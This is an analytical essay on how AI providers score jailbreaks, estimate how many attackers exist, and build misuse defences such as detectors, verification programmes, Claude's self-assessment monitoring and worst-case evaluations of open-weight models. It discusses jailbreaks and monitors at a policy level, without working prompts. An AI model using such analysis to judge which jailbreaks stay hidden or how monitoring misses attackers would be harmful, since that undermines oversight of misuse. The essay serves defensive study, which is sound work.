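Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. A jailbreak's capability gain can therefore fall even if neither the jailbreak nor the model changes, and a provider that doesn't keep track of attackers' tools will overrate old jailbreaks.

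A jailbreak's discoverability depends on how many attackers are searching for it. Suppose each skilled operator has a one-in-1,000 chance per month of finding a certain jailbreak. With 36 operators, the chance that at least one finds it within a month is about 4%. With 120 it is 11%, and with 980 it is 62%. These operator counts are the low, middle and high estimates from the 40 planted accounts, so the provider couldn't say whether the jailbreak was likely to stay secret. Red-teamers can show how long one person takes to find the jailbreak, but not how many people are searching.

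The scale also leaves out how many attackers would use a jailbreak. A jailbreak that accelerates experts scores higher on capability gain than one that helps only novices, which makes sense for the harm one attacker could do. But if there are enough novices, the second jailbreak could do more harm in total. The scale is best suited to comparing the jailbreaks themselves, and a provider that wants to compare their expected harm has to add its own estimate of how many attackers would use each one.

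Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum added a proposal to Anthropic's draft in November: a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. A shared scale would at least let a tester and a company see which score they disagree about, though they could still disagree about the attackers.

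### What providers say they changed

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of how its records affected its defences. Guru and colleagues report that the company updated its detectors after studying 832 banned accounts, and that it now blocks prohibited requests on its most capable models. It is also developing ways to detect AI agents that carry out many steps of an attack or choose their own next steps. Riskier dual-use work goes through a Cyber Verification Program so defenders can continue doing it.

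The changes to the detectors resemble defence B, since they target what distinguishes the most dangerous actors rather than what most attackers do. The study's findings are also a reason not to use the simpler defence of restricting the coding agent Claude Code. That would have affected 80% of the accounts, but people who used Claude Code were no riskier than those who used other interfaces.

Guru and colleagues don't report how many more attackers the changes caught or how many innocent users they affected. Readers also can't tell which changes Anthropic would have made without studying the 832 accounts, though it would probably have blocked ransomware development anyway.

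*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer defence and reports some measurements of it. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation immediately after responding. Claude reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text.

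On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining conversations. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they aren't detection probabilities for real attackers. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct at these rates, so reviewers would need the urgency scores to decide which flagged conversations to read first.

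Zhang and colleagues say that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This confirms that the earlier log was incomplete. Part of any increase in recorded misuse after June therefore probably comes from the new detector.

### Planning for the worst plausible attacker

All these calculations weight attackers by how common they are or how likely they are to succeed. A provider could instead build defences to stop the worst attacker who might plausibly appear, regardless of the estimate.

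OpenAI did something similar before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at harmful biology and hacking tasks. Even then, it did less well than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high biological risk. Planning for the worst made sense in this case because anyone could download gpt-oss, OpenAI couldn't take it back, and OpenAI would have no abuse log from which to learn who was attacking.

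The argument is weaker for hosted models, but it still applies. When the detection probability might be close to zero, the log can't put an upper limit on the number of attackers, and a small estimate mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions. The people with the best jailbreaks may be saving them, so the log could show nothing unusual until they use them. One skilled person can also supply jailbreaks to thousands of unskilled people. And if a single success could kill many people, the provider can't put off its defences until it learns whether its estimate was right.

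Defending against such an attacker has serious drawbacks, however, and much of the burden falls on innocent users. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about a programme that gives selected organisations early access to its strongest cyber model, says that making safeguards both strong and precise enough is a major challenge.

Suppose defence B wrongly flags 1,000 of the provider's million users, while A wrongly flags nobody. B prevents 330 more units of harm, so it is still better if each false alarm does less than 0.33 units of harm, a third of the harm done by an uncaught criminal. A stricter version of B might catch 24 more operators instead of 12, but wrongly flag 10,000 people. Catching the additional 12 operators would prevent another 600 units of harm but cause another 9,000 false alarms, so the stricter version is worse than B if each false alarm does more than about 0.07 units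 of harm.

Cautious assumptions also compound, so an analyst who doubles each of four factors in a risk model to be safe ends up with 16 times the original risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Worst-case planning has no obvious stopping point, since an analyst can always imagine a more capable attacker. The most capable attackers may also have the least to gain from a jailbreak. An intelligence service that can run its own models would lose little if a commercial model refused to help, so a defence aimed at that service could inconvenience everyone else while preventing almost no harm.

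The choice between planning for the worst case and using expected harm depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible and whether the defence would stop the attacker. Worst-case planning is most justified for biological weapons, because a successful attack could be catastrophic, intent is hard to infer from logs, and even a rough safeguard can stop a novice who has no other source of expert help. For fraud and most hacking, attacks are frequent enough to measure, and a company can correct a mistake before it becomes a disaster. Expected harm is a better guide there, because planning for an imaginary, highly skilled hacker takes money away from stopping criminals who are robbing people now.

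A provider can also reduce the conflict by finding out more about its users. A scheme such as the Cyber Verification Program lets it be strict with unknown users while still allowing known defenders to work, so the strict setting causes fewer harmful refusals. However, small companies and independent researchers may find it harder to prove who they are. The provider also still has to monitor verified accounts, because an intruder who steals a verified customer's key would get the same access.
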